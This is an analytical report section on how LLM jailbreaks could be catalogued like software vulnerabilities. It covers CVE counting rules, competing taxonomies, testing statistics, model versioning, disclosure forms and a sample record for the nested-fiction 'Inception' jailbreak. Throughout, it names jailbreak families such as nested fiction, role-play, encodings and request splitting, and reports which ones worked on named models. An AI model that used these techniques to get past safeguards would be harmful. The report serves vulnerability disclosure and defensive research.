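| MITRE ATLAS | LLM Jailbreak | AML.T0054 |

The CERT/CC and Promptfoo entries are probably about the same family. Promptfoo's *Nested-Scene LLM Jailbreak* summarises *DeepInception*, a November 2023 paper. CERT/CC published its note (Cullen, 2025) about 17 months later. Kuszmar, who reported Inception, may well have found the method independently. With a shared identifier for the family, CERT/CC could have connected his report to the earlier research straight away.

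0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Choose Your Own Adventure" Tactic* is harder to classify. It describes a jailbreak that uses an interactive story, which is certainly fiction, but whether it is *nested* fiction depends on how strictly one defines the family. AVID has an entry with the same title, which evidently came from 0DIN. It also has separately numbered entries for "Story Teller", "Screenplay Deception" and "Show Character Role-Playing", and a broad definition of the family could include all three.

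The entries also differ on practical details, such as which models a technique works on. CERT/CC's entry reports that nested fiction worked on Gemini in 2025. Promptfoo's entry doesn't mention Gemini, and it gives the number of tested models as four in one place but names six in another, including Llama 2 and GPT-4.

Twelve organisations had twelve names for the phf flaw, but anyone could check whether two names meant the same flaw by looking at the phf program. Whether two entries for nested fiction match depends on how someone defines the technique, because there is no program to inspect.

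## When are two jailbreaks the same entry?

Under the CVE Program's counting rules, a jailbreak family would probably get one identifier for each service it works on. A CNA could also defend a single identifier, or several hundred, because the main rule depends on what a supplier can fix separately, and fixes for jailbreaks seldom correspond to families. Researchers who classify jailbreaks recognise many of the same tricks but draw the boundaries between them differently, so their work doesn't provide a firm answer either.

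All of this assumes that a CNA has already accepted the jailbreak as a vulnerability, which the rules neither require nor forbid.

### The counting rules

The program's main test is whether two flaws are "Independently Fixable", meaning that one can be fixed without fixing the other. CNAs should consider this when deciding whether they have one vulnerability or several (rule 4.1.9), and they should give independently fixable vulnerabilities different identifiers (4.2.11). For example, if repairing a website's faulty login page doesn't repair its faulty upload form, the two flaws should get separate identifiers. A CNA that can't tell whether flaws are independently fixable should assign only one identifier (4.2.12).

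Flaws that depend on each other count as one. In the rules' example, a program writes past the end of its allotted memory (a buffer overflow) only after a number has grown too large for its own storage (4.1.10). A CNA must not give different identifiers to two vulnerabilities that are fully interdependent (4.2.15).

Time Bandit is hard to count under these rules. It worked only because the model answered and ChatGPT failed to stop the answer, which suggests one vulnerability, but OpenAI could have fixed either failure separately, which suggests two.

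Two more rules cover flaws that appear in several products:

| Situation | Rule | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| The products share the vulnerable code | 4.2.13 | One (binding) |
| They don't share it, or the CNA can't tell | 4.2.13 | One for each product (recommended) |
| The products use another product's functionality or specification, and there is a secure way to use it | 4.2.14 | One for each known vulnerable implementation (binding) |
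| As above, but there is no secure way | 4.2.14 | One (binding) |
| As above, but the CNA can't tell | 4.2.14 | One for each known vulnerable implementation (recommended) |

One identifier can cover many companies' products. In 2023, for example, a denial-of-service flaw in HTTP/2, a protocol for loading web pages, received the identifier CVE-2023-44487, which covered web servers from many suppliers.

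### From one entry to 800

Suppose that one jailbreak family works on eight services, that each service has had five versions, and that people have written twenty phrasings of the jailbreak, all of which work everywhere. These figures are invented, but eight services is what CERT/CC found for Inception. The number of entries depends on what each one stands for:

| What one entry stands for | Entries | Rules that could lead there |
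|---|---|---|
| The family | 1 | 4.2.13, if the services share the vulnerable code, or 4.2.14, if they rely on something nobody can use securely |
| The family on one service | 8 | 4.2.13, if the services don't share the code or the CNA can't tell |
| The family on one version of one service | 8 × 5 = 40 | 4.2.8, if every new version was an incomplete fix |
| One phrasing on one version of one service | 8 × 5 × 20 = 800 | 4.2.11, read as literally as possible, along with 4.2.8 |

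Eight identifiers is the easiest total to defend. As far as outsiders can tell, the suppliers trained their models separately, so the models share no known code. If a CNA is unsure whether they do, rule 4.2.13 still recommends separate identifiers.

Rule 4.2.14 is about the functionality or specification of another *product*, and language models in general aren't a product, so the rule doesn't support a single identifier. The argument for one also assumes that nobody can make language models secure because they all take instructions as ordinary text, but there is evidence that some companies have found a more secure way. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested 1,500 jailbreaks for FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, and found many that worked reliably on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none that did on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

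It is harder to reach forty identifiers, because a CVE record can list several versions of a product, so five affected versions normally belong in one record. A CNA also must not assign a second identifier just because the same vulnerability exists in a version that the supplier no longer supports (4.2.17.8). However, when a fix is incomplete, a CNA may treat the remaining insecurity as a new vulnerability with a new identifier (4.2.8). If each service's last four versions were failed attempts to stop the family, a CNA could either assign five identifiers per service or keep using the first one.

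To get to 800, a CNA would have to treat each phrasing as a separate flaw. One argument for doing so is that a supplier can block one phrasing and leave the other nineteen working. But most CNAs would presumably treat the twenty phrasings as demonstrations of one flaw, as they would if twenty different files crashed the same program in the same way.

Under the rules for doubtful cases, a CNA should assign one identifier if it doesn't know whether the phrasings can be fixed independently, but several if it doesn't know whether the services share code. A CNA that is unsure about both would therefore assign eight. By the same reasoning, the two jailbreaks in CERT/CC's Inception note would get fifteen.

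A CNA can correct a bad choice later, since the rules let it merge or split identifiers (4.5.3.8 and 4.5.3.9). However, merging eight entries into one means rejecting seven published identifiers that people may already have cited. Splitting one entry into eight keeps the old identifier in use, but makes every earlier report that used it ambiguous.

### Services that share a model

If two of the eight services run the same model, the total falls to seven, provided that the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which determine its output) count as code. Treating them as code seems reasonable when both services run the same file. But if the weakness is in a filter that each company wrote for itself, the services don't share the flawed code, and the total stays at eight.

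An app built on another company's model can be treated like a product that contains a vulnerable library. The product's advisory should cite the library's identifier (4.1.11), and if both suppliers are CNAs, the product's supplier must let the library's supplier decide first (4.2.16.6). The advisory for a tutoring app that runs on ChatGPT would then cite OpenAI's identifier, if there were one. The app might need its own identifier under 4.2.14 if OpenAI had documented a secure way to use the model, such as with a particular filter switched on, and the app's developer had ignored it.

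Whether two jailbreaks are the same entry is harder to decide for fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, which changes its weights. The nearest equivalent in ordinary software is a fork, a copy of a program that another team modifies. If a fork still contains the faulty function, it shares the original's identifier, and anyone with the source code can check whether the function is there. Nobody can check a model's weights this way, because nobody knows which weights make a model vulnerable to nested fiction.

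The fine-tuned model might even fail for a different reason from the original. Hong, Feng and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK*, a large survey of attacks and defences, that safety training typically changes only a small fraction of a model's parameters, and that further training can overwrite those changes. So Inception might work on the original because its refusal training never covered nested fiction, and on the fine-tuned copy because it has lost much of that training.

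Testing both models with the same jailbreak doesn't help much. When two ordinary programs fail on the same strange input, copied code is a good guess. But Inception worked on services from eight suppliers, so its success on two models is weak evidence that they are related. A CNA probably couldn't tell, and the rule would then recommend separate identifiers.

### What counts as a fix

The "independently fixable" test works for ordinary software because people broadly agree on what a fix is. The supplier corrects the faulty code, and every input that triggered the fault stops working. A firewall rule that blocks one malicious file is a stopgap, so people don't count vulnerabilities by counting firewall rules.

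Nobody can point to the faulty code behind a jailbreak, so it is much less clear which changes are fixes and which are stopgaps. Suppliers can respond in at least four ways, and each would lead to a different number of entries.

Companies can block a particular wording of a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues expected published prompts to work poorly when copied exactly, because companies patch the ones that circulate widely, so they wrote new text for the underlying method. If blocking a wording counts as a fix, twenty phrasings of the same method are each independently fixable.

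Developers can train a model to recognise a style of attack. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight downloadable models for MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers when a jailbreak was added to a harmful request than when the request was plain. One possible explanation is that these models refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for, but the result might also come from errors in the automated scoring or from models that failed to interpret the altered requests. A fix that makes a model refuse a style of attack would suit a catalogue entry that covers a family of jailbreaks quite well.

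Safeguards can protect one subject and not others. Timm and colleagues tested two versions of Grok on requests about biological, chemical, explosive, and radiological or nuclear weapons, and about cyberattacks. Ten of their expert-built jailbreaks worked reliably on Grok 4.3 for biology. None did on Grok 4.5, but at least as many as before worked in each of the other four areas. Their report doesn't include what Grok's developer changed. If the developer strengthened the safeguards for biology only, a single jailbreak could be fixed for biology but still work in the other four areas, and a strict CNA could split one entry into five.

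Finally, suppliers can check the model's answers. A classifier that looks for weapons instructions in those answers can detect them whether the user used role-play or a text encoding. One update to it might stop dozens of jailbreak families on the same day.

Under the rule, two flaws are separate if somebody can fix one alone, even if a broader measure would deal with both, as switching off a server deals with every flaw on it. A shared fix therefore doesn't make those dozens of families one vulnerability. Taken literally, the test keeps splitting flaws until it reaches the narrowest fix available. For text, that fix blocks a single string, which is how the count gets to 800.

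A CNA could avoid this because the rules leave the interpretation of "Independently Fixable" to its judgment (4.4). It could decide that a change counts as a fix only if it also stops paraphrases. That would be sensible, but the CNA would have to invent this extra condition, and another CNA might choose a different one. The choice would matter more if the program's board made separate identifiers a binding requirement.

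### Sixty-seven building blocks

So far the example has treated a family as something with clear edges. In practice, attackers mix methods. Timm and colleagues designed their classification around this, with three levels:

- A *primitive* is one technique, such as giving the model a persona.
- A *composite* is two or more primitives together.
- A *variant* is a composite with every detail filled in, and is what the researchers actually run and score.

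The list contains 67 primitives. Twenty-three are core strategies, which carry the harmful request and can work alone. Another 21 are augmentations, which support the request without containing it. Seventeen are transformations, which change the form of the text, and six are follow-ups, fixed messages sent after the model's first answer.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Each primitive is either in or out, so ten primitives can form 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 non-empty sets, and an eleventh raises the total to 2,047. Not all of these would be usable, because Timm and colleagues build each variant from one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transformation and at most one follow-up. If the ten were three core strategies, three augmentations, two transformations and two follow-ups, they would form 3 × 2³ × 3 × 3 = 216 valid sets. Timm and colleagues estimate that all 67 primitives,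 with their details, yield more than 100 million variants.

A catalogue could avoid most of this by numbering the primitives and letting each report cite as many as apply. It would then have 67 entries, and a new technique would add one more instead of doubling the list.

The drawback is that a primitive often isn't a vulnerability in any ordinary sense. An augmentation does nothing without a request to support. In the random tests, some primitives didn't change the success rate or slightly lowered it, and others helped on one model or subject but not on another. An attack works because of its particular combination of primitives, and a list of primitives doesn't record which combinations work.

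Giving each working variant its own entry would instead make the entries too narrow. Of the 1,500 variants the researchers tested, 448 worked reliably on Grok 4.5 in at least one subject and 249 did on Gemini 3.1 Pro. This one project would have added at least 448 entries to the catalogue, many of them closely related.

Timm and colleagues needed to allow for those relatives when they estimated what it costs an attacker to find a working jailbreak, since ten variations on one idea expose a model less than ten unrelated ideas. They measure the overlap between two jailbreaks as the number of primitives they share divided by the number that appear in either:

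overlap(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

A jailbreak made of primitives 1, 2 and 3 and another made of 2, 3 and 4 share two of the four primitives they use between them, so their overlap is 0.5. The researchers then calculate an effective number of distinct jailbreaks. If all *n* jailbreaks have equal weight, this is *n*² divided by the sum of the overlaps between every ordered pair, counting each jailbreak's overlap with itself as 1. For the two in the example, it is 4 / (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or about 1.3. Ten jailbreaks would count as one if they all had identical parts and as ten if they had no parts in common.

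This overlap score is good for discounting near-duplicates in a cost estimate. It is less useful for assigning identifiers, because two jailbreaks either share an identifier or don't. Suppose a catalogue gives two jailbreaks the same identifier only if they overlap by at least 0.5. A third jailbreak, made of primitives 3, 4 and 5, overlaps the second by 0.5 but the first by only 0.2. The second must then share an identifier with both the first and the third, while the first and third must have different ones, so no assignment can follow the rule.

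The overlap also depends on the rest of the collection, because the formula excludes any primitive that every jailbreak in the collection contains. Adding a jailbreak that lacks one of these primitives can therefore change how similar two older jailbreaks appear.

### How researchers sort jailbreaks

In an early approach, Shen and colleagues collected jailbreak prompts posted online and clustered the similar ones. Comparing texts can find lightly edited copies, such as successive versions of DAN, but it is less good at matching prompts that use the same trick and share almost no words.

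Later collections are much larger but no better sorted. JailbreakDB, which Hong and colleagues released with their survey, has 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources. Its "tactic" column holds only a 1 or a 0, for whether the prompt uses any jailbreak tactic, so nobody can use it to pick out the role-play prompts.

The sizes of the sources also show that prompts are a poor unit for counting jailbreaks. ReNeLLM, a method that uses a language model to rewrite requests, supplied 125,494 prompts, more than a quarter of the total. DeepInception, the nested-fiction method in Promptfoo's database, supplied 64. ReNeLLM supplied about two thousand times as many because it generates prompts automatically, not because it represents that many more vulnerabilities.

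In their survey, Hong and colleagues let each attack method have several labels, because they consider the boundaries between techniques fluid. Seven of the 18 attacks they implemented have more than one. The classification still isn't entirely consistent. The survey's text presents DrAttack as an example of splitting a request into harmless-looking parts, but its table of implemented attacks lists DrAttack under multi-turn attacks.

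MLCommons took the opposite approach. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, set out a classification, known as version 0.7, in which every prompt must go into exactly one category. It has four families:

- *Perturbation* changes the surface of a request and keeps its meaning.
- *Encoding Abuse* hides the request in a code or a data format.
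- *Overt Carriers* are open attempts to override the rules, including role-play.
- *Composition & Ordering* depends on how the parts of a prompt fit together.

These divide into eight categories and then into seventeen "leaves". The October 2026 benchmark uses the same scheme.

The MLCommons team's rule that each prompt belongs to one leaf would suit an identifier system. So would its requirements that every leaf have a real example and that new leaves not force anyone to reclassify old prompts. But the one-leaf rule works partly because the team left out the hardest cases. Version 0.7 doesn't cover multi-turn attacks or prompts that mix techniques when none clearly dominates. Timm and colleagues found that combining techniques often makes a jailbreak more effective, so the mixed prompts left out may be among the most important.

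(The team also graded eight earlier classifications against six requirements. Hong and colleagues' met two, and the team's own met all six. That is less impressive than it sounds, since the same people wrote the requirements.)

A third scheme makes comparison easier because its developers noted which of their categories correspond to other people's. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, had 48 students attack an Italian language model and sorted the 1,364 resulting conversations into seven families, allowing for combinations. The three schemes place some common tricks like this:

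| Trick | Giarrusso and colleagues | Hong and colleagues | MLCommons 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Impersonation Attacks & Fictional Scenarios | Intent Concealment, and also Behavior Vulnerabilities | Overt Carriers |
| Text encodings | Encoding & Obfuscation | Obfuscation and Encoding | Encoding Abuse |
| Deliberate misspellings | Encoding & Obfuscation | Obfuscation and Encoding | Perturbation |
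| Paraphrase | Encoding & Obfuscation | Substitution and Synonyms | Perturbation |
| Splitting a request into parts | Cognitive Overload & Attention Misalignment | Decomposition | Composition & Ordering |

All three schemes cover every trick in the table, but they group them differently. Misspelling and paraphrase share a family in two of the schemes, while misspelling and encoding share one in a different pair of schemes. The family names also vary. According to Giarrusso and colleagues, earlier researchers called roughly the same role-play family "Cognitive Hacking", "Pretending" and "Virtualization".

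The tricks in the left-hand column would therefore make better entries than the families above them. A catalogue that numbered misspelling, paraphrase and encoding separately could let each research group arrange them as it liked, which is close to what Mann and Christey wanted from CVE in 1999. Its editors would still need to decide how finely to divide the tricks. A fair test of their divisions would be to give several people the same few hundred prompts and see whether they assigned the same numbers.

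### Four ways to test for sameness

A catalogue needs a test that lets people working independently agree on whether two jailbreaks are the same entry. The test could compare their wording, their method, their cause or the effect of a fix on them.

Wording is the easiest criterion to check because a program can quickly compare two texts. Matching by wording suits filters that look for known prompts, but every paraphrase would need a new identifier.

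Nearly all the research schemes sort jailbreaks by method, as do people who talk about "role-play jailbreaks". An entry based on method still applies when a prompt is reworded, and people outside the company that made the model can use it. But someone has to judge where one method ends and another begins. Hong and colleagues, for example, describe ReNeLLM as placing requests inside layers of narrative, which sounds very much like DeepInception. Yet the two share no label in their table of attacks, because the table labels ReNeLLM by how it generates prompts and DeepInception by how it disguises the request.

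Some researchers group jailbreaks by the attacker's goal, which is an even looser criterion. Another survey with the same short title, *SoK* (2026), groups multi-turn jailbreaks by intent and warns that methods with the same label can work quite differently.

Cause would be the most satisfying test, because it is closest to how people think about software flaws. By this test, two jailbreaks that exploit the same weakness inside the model are the same problem, however different they look. Giarrusso and colleagues cite an influential 2023 proposal by Wei and others that jailbreaks exploit two failures of safety training. One is competing objectives, where the model's training to be helpful conflicts with its training to refuse. The other is mismatched generalisation, where a request looks so unlike the examples in safety training that it doesn't trigger a refusal. Unusual encodings are the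 standard example of the second.

Two causes are too few to tell jailbreaks apart, though, and a jailbreak can use both. Finer causes are hard to establish. Hong and colleagues also have a separate list of vulnerabilities in models. They discuss DeepInception under two of its headings, conditional compliance and role-play, and ReNeLLM's layered stories under a third. Outsiders can't look inside a hosted model to see which heading is right, and even the company that made it may not know.

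Whether two jailbreaks respond to the same fix is the criterion closest to the CVE Program's own test, and a supplier could check it by experiment. It could train a filter on half of the known nested-fiction prompts, then try it on the other half and on prompts from other families. If the filter stopped most of the unseen nested-fiction prompts and little else, that would be decent evidence that they form a single family. If it also stopped all role-play, the family would be too narrow. The result would apply only to one model and one kind of filter, and another supplier might get a different result. The experiment also requires a collection of prompts already sorted by method.

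Comparing methods is therefore the most practical test for a public catalogue, with the fix experiment as a check where a supplier is willing to run it. Wording fits better inside an entry, as a list of known examples, and the entry can also explain the cause when somebody finds it.

### Is a family a CVE or a CWE?

A family is more like a CWE type than a CVE vulnerability because it appears in many products, it remains after one supplier fixes one product, and new examples keep turning up.

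The fullest attempt to classify AI flaws by cause comes from RAND, a US research institute. Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, went through the parts of a generative AI system, from its training data to the interface that users see, and looked for places where weaknesses arise. They found 31 classes. Most differ fundamentally from software bugs, because they come from the data, the design of the model or the trade-offs made in training, and many are only partly patchable. (Alhajjar also contributed to the MLCommons classification, which sorts by method, so the two approaches aren't rival camps.)

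If that is right about jailbreaks, it is a stronger objection to the CVE Program's test than any argument about paraphrases. The test depends on whether a supplier can fix two flaws independently, which makes little sense when the supplier can't completely fix either. Alhajjar and colleagues recommend treating such weaknesses as structural risks and managing them with monitoring and limits on how people use the system. They also want clear criteria for how catalogues should classify AI weaknesses, which would be a better basis for numbering jailbreaks than a test designed for code.

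The 31 classes wouldn't replace a list of jailbreak families. They cover the whole system, including poisoned training data, so many families would presumably fall into a few classes. A defender who learned that a service was weak at the "prompt boundary" would still want to know whether nested fiction worked on it.

There is also a problem with calling a family a CWE type. CWE describes a fault in a product, while a family describes what an attacker does. For Inception, the different entries would be roughly these:

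| Kind of entry | What it would say |
|---|---|
| Technique, as in ATLAS | An attacker nests one fictional scene inside another to get past a model's safeguards |
| Weakness, as in CWE | A model's refusal training doesn't carry over to requests inside fiction |
| Vulnerability, as in CVE | A named service, on a given date, answers forbidden requests inside nested fiction |

The family itself is the first of these. It is closer to a weakness than to a vulnerability, but closest to a technique, and it fits into ATLAS's existing structure as a sub-technique of AML.T0054. The weakness is a claim about why the technique works, and that claim could turn out to be wrong without affecting the technique's entry. The count of eight comes from the third row, because each service either answers or doesn't.

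A CWE entry for jailbreaks would be useful mainly if other records cited it. CWE types get much of their value from the thousands of CVE records that cite them, which show how common each kind of mistake is and in which products. With no CVE records for jailbreaks, a new CWE type would have almost no records filed under it.

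## How can a record say which models are affected, and for how long?

Even if everyone agreed to give nested fiction a single number, its record would still have to list the models it works on. This is simple for ordinary software. The guardrail bypass in n8n affects versions before 2.10.0, so a company can check which version it runs and upgrade if necessary. A jailbreak record can't work this way because a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time, and its host can change the model overnight without changing its name.

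### Twenty refusals prove little

A model's answers are partly random by design, depending on its temperature setting. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a second, unintended source of variation. A hosted model processes many users' requests together and on different chips, which slightly shifts the probabilities behind each word, so a tester who sets the temperature to zero may still get different answers to the same prompt.

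*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that nearly one in five prompts received both the lowest and the highest possible score across ten separate answers.

Suppose a tester tries a jailbreak 20 times and the model refuses every time. If the jailbreak's true success rate is *p*, the chance of 20 refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰. At 95% confidence, the tester can rule out only rates that make this chance smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.14, so the jailbreak could still work about one time in seven.

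An attacker needs only one success. A jailbreak that works 5% of the time has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, because the chance that all 100 fail is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

Ruling out low success rates takes a lot of testing:

| To rule out a success rate above | Attempts needed, all of them failures |
|---|---|
| 14% | 20 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

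These figures assume that every attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed. But a jailbreak with an average success rate of 5% might work one time in twenty on every request, or every time on one request in twenty and never on the others. Repetition helps the attacker only in the first case. A record should therefore give the number of different requests as well as the number of attempts.

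Repetition can also work without any jailbreak. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2, a small model from 2023, 100 times each. One of their automated judges marked at least one answer as successful for half of the requests, but none when the model answered each request only once. A jailbreak's success rate therefore means little unless it is compared with the rate for the plain request.

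### What the judge counts as success

Nguyen and colleagues also tested DeepInception, the nested-fiction method, on three small downloadable models. They used 50 requests per model, with one answer to each, and three ways of judging the answers:

| Judge | Successes out of 150 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A search for common refusal phrases, with success meaning that none appears | 99 | 66.0% |
| A classifier trained on human preferences | 0 | 0% |
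| A language model following a published scoring guide | 56 | 37.3% |

One experiment could therefore support an entry that lists all three models as affected or one that lists none. The phrase search is the easiest judge to discount. When the attacker translated requests into less common languages, the phrase search counted 96.0% as successes, while the language-model judge counted 2.7%. Of 50 final answers from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. Choosing between the other two judges is harder because the study has no independent human labels to compare them with.

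Labelling answers by hand also takes a lot of work. For the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues had nine people label the same 40 answers, and they mostly agreed on which were unsafe. One person then labelled the rest of the 859 answers. The benchmark's automated judges missed 16.4% of the answers that people had labelled unsafe and flagged 37.9% of those labelled safe.

At that rate, a judge would report about 114 successes in 300 attempts on a model that had refused every time. But the rate can't have held in the benchmark itself, because the judges would then have flagged about 38% of the answers to jailbreak prompts even if every answer had been safe, and they flagged only 18.65%. The error rate evidently depends on which answers the judges see, so a tester can't measure it once and subtract it from later results.

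### Same name, different system

Model names are often aliases. An alias points to whichever version the developer currently recommends, while a snapshot is one fixed version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek has offered the alias "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind it several times. A 2024 record that lists "deepseek-chat" as affected therefore refers to a model that is no longer available under that name.

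Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers that sell access to their models. All nine offer dated or versioned names, but only five document how to request a fixed snapshot, and two publish a list of which snapshot each alias currently uses. None gives outsiders a way to confirm that they are using the same model the developer evaluated for safety. Six have terms of service that restrict or could discourage benchmarking.

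A record that names only a model snapshot is incomplete, because the model is only part of the service. A developer can replace a safety classifier, edit the hidden instructions or send some requests to a different model without changing the snapshot. A new classifier may affect whether a jailbreak works more than a new model does.

Outsiders can detect some of these changes. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first piece of text in each reply. They found 37 likely changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. So even a downloadable model's name doesn't identify exactly what is running when another company hosts it, since the host may have compressed the model or changed its software.

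This monitoring costs only about 14 cents a year per model, and a catalogue could use it to decide when to retest. But fewer than a quarter of the models on one large gateway return the necessary probabilities, and the method would probably miss a classifier that screens answers after the model has written them.

Whether a jailbreak works also depends on the product built around the model. Maple and colleagues expect systems with added guardrails to resist jailbreaks better than bare models do. A jailbreak could therefore work on the bare model but fail in the finished service, in which case a single "affected" label for both would be wrong.

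The CERT Coordination Center listed eight services in its Inception note without giving a version or access route for any of them. Cullen warns in the machine-readable note that it mainly identifies vendors, not specific products.

### Old jailbreaks on newer models

Published jailbreaks tend to work less well on newer models. *JailMeter* (2026) retested 11 methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT series, and success rates generally fell with each generation. Larger models were sometimes easier to jailbreak because they were better at following elaborate prompts. Newer models also aren't always safer. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the newest of three models did worst on the tests that were run on all three.

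Maple and colleagues couldn't reproduce some published success rates. They suggest newer models may resist attacks from several years ago, and that attacks tuned to one model often transfer poorly. They also think the original researchers may have defined success more loosely, in which case some of the apparent decline comes from the difference in definitions.

Broad families last longer than individual prompts. In the same benchmark, role-play and template jailbreaks still got unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, the highest rate of any category. Almost three years after DeepInception appeared, Nguyen and colleagues reported results for it on Qwen3-8B, the newest of their three models. It worked on half of their requests according to the language-model judge but, as before, on none according to the other trained judge.

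None of these studies followed one jailbreak on one hosted service from publication until it stopped working, so they don't provide a typical lifetime that a catalogue could use as an expiry date.

A result for one model is also a weak guide to its successor. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took 75 small models, three trained on each of 25 datasets. The three differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data. The researchers then made two versions of each model by applying the same safety training in two different orders, which produced 150 models.

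The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs from the same original training run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data. But the prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another run.

These models have at most a billion parameters, and the researchers measured whether a model refused, which is a looser test than whether its answer was harmful. Still, if the pattern holds for larger models, a developer that retrains a model from scratch should expect old jailbreaks to remain a threat, though the most effective ones may change. A catalogue should mark the new model "unknown" until somebody tests it.

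### What "affected" and "fixed" should mean

"Affected" should summarise a test in which a jailbreak succeeded in a stated number of attempts on a named model version, through a named access route, on a given date. The record should also include the settings and the judging method. Without them, a second tester who gets a different result can't tell whether the model or the test has changed.

A record should list a jailbreak as "fixed" only if that test has been repeated after the developer made a change. Suppose the jailbreak worked in 8 of 20 attempts before the change and in none of 20 afterwards. The change clearly helped, but the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. If the jailbreak failed in all of 299 attempts, the developer could say that the rate was probably below 1%. A rate near 1% might be acceptable for rude jokes but far too high for weapons instructions, so the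 record should give the number and let readers decide whether it is low enough.

The repeat test also needs new wordings from the same family, in case the developer has only blocked the prompts from the first test.

### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, propose a reporting process in which evidence about a model must be statistically valid. In their example, everyone expects a spam filter to miss some emails, so a report of one missed email is of little use to the vendor, but a reliable way past the filter is worth reporting. They accept that some failures are serious enough to count even if they happen only once, and leave the threshold to case-by-case judgment.

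Under the proposal, the vendor first publishes a document that states the model's purpose and known limits. A reporter then submits prompts and answers that seem to contradict the document. A single example is enough to submit, but the vendor can ask for more data or reject the report on statistical grounds. The reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which can see the vendor's confidential data.

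This would help with jailbreaks because reporters tend to show their successes. Three screenshots of forbidden answers look the same whether they came from three attempts or a thousand. A panel could ask for the total number of attempts and check a vendor's claim that the model's failures were within the normal error rate.

Once the vendor or panel accepts a report, the system keeps the examples and reruns them periodically. Cattell and colleagues want this because a flaw that disappears in one version can return in a later one. With these reruns, a jailbreak record would list a series of dated results instead of just "fixed".

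The proposal's weak point is that vendors write the documents that define a flaw. One of its examples of acceptable scope is a model with "no protections", for which prompt injection is out of scope. A vendor could exclude all jailbreaks by listing them as a known limitation. The panel can consider common uses that the vendor failed to anticipate, but it is less clear that it could overrule an explicit exclusion.

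### FLARE-AI

Reporting forms seldom have fields for the details that a useful record needs. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems from AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. The number of fields ranged from 7 in OpenAI's bug bounty form to 53 in MITRE ATLAS's form. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and eight had a process for coordinating with other organisations.

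Most of the forms asked only for the model's name or left further details to a free-text box. "Claude" could mean any of several models, in different modes, used through Anthropic's website, its API or another company's product, such as Cursor. Developers told the researchers that they also need the version, the access route and the user's location, because location can determine which laws apply.

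Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC and AVID. Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting flaws they had already found. They wanted it to be short, while the people who receive reports wanted more detail. Some security researchers worried that reports differing only by small changes to a prompt would flood the system. Academics were unsure whether to select every affected model or just indicate how widespread a flaw was.

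The resulting system, FLARE-AI, takes reporters through eight steps. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already happened, whether someone could exploit the flaw deliberately, and whether the flaw involves child sexual abuse material. If the reporter answers yes to the last, the system stops the report and directs them to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which later questions appear.

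A report can have up to 30 fields, six of which are compulsory. The core fields cover the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the impact and the time. Reporters can add steps to reproduce the flaw, statistical results, files, publication plans and a session identifier that helps the developer find its logs.

FLARE-AI produces a file in JSON-LD, a data format that labels each item and can link it to outside information, so that a program can recognise when two reports are about the same system. FLARE-AI then suggests recipients, such as the model's developer, CERT/CC and incident databases. The reporter chooses among them or downloads the file. FLARE-AI doesn't store a copy by default. The team designed the files to convert into the formats that CVE, AVID, CERT/CC and CISA use.

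Much of FLARE-AI's routing of reports is still planned. Its public demo, launched on 1 July, could deliver reports to only a few organisations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). The team hasn't yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

The example file from Longpre and colleagues also has some of the problems they found elsewhere. It lists the system as "OpenAI (ChatGPT, API, Playground)" and the version as "GPT-3.5-Turbo", which combines three access routes and doesn't identify a snapshot. It lists the flaw's prevalence as "uncommon", without a rate. FLARE-AI already changes its questions to suit the report, so for jailbreaks it could include fields for a snapshot, a single access route, the number of attempts and the judging method.

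### A sample record for Inception

The following record is an illustration, and no catalogue has issued it. Like AVID, it separates the general problem from individual findings. The family entry holds what should stay the same when models change:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | EXAMPLE-JB-0001 (invented) |
| Name | Inception |
| Other names | DeepInception and Nested-Scene LLM Jailbreak (probable matches) |
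| Description | Nests one fictional scene inside another to get past a model's safeguards |
| Broader technique | AML.T0054, LLM Jailbreak |
| Related entries | VU#667211.1, LMVD-059ae548 |
| Restricted test material | Held by a named coordinator, with a contact for access requests |
| Merged, split or superseded | None so far |

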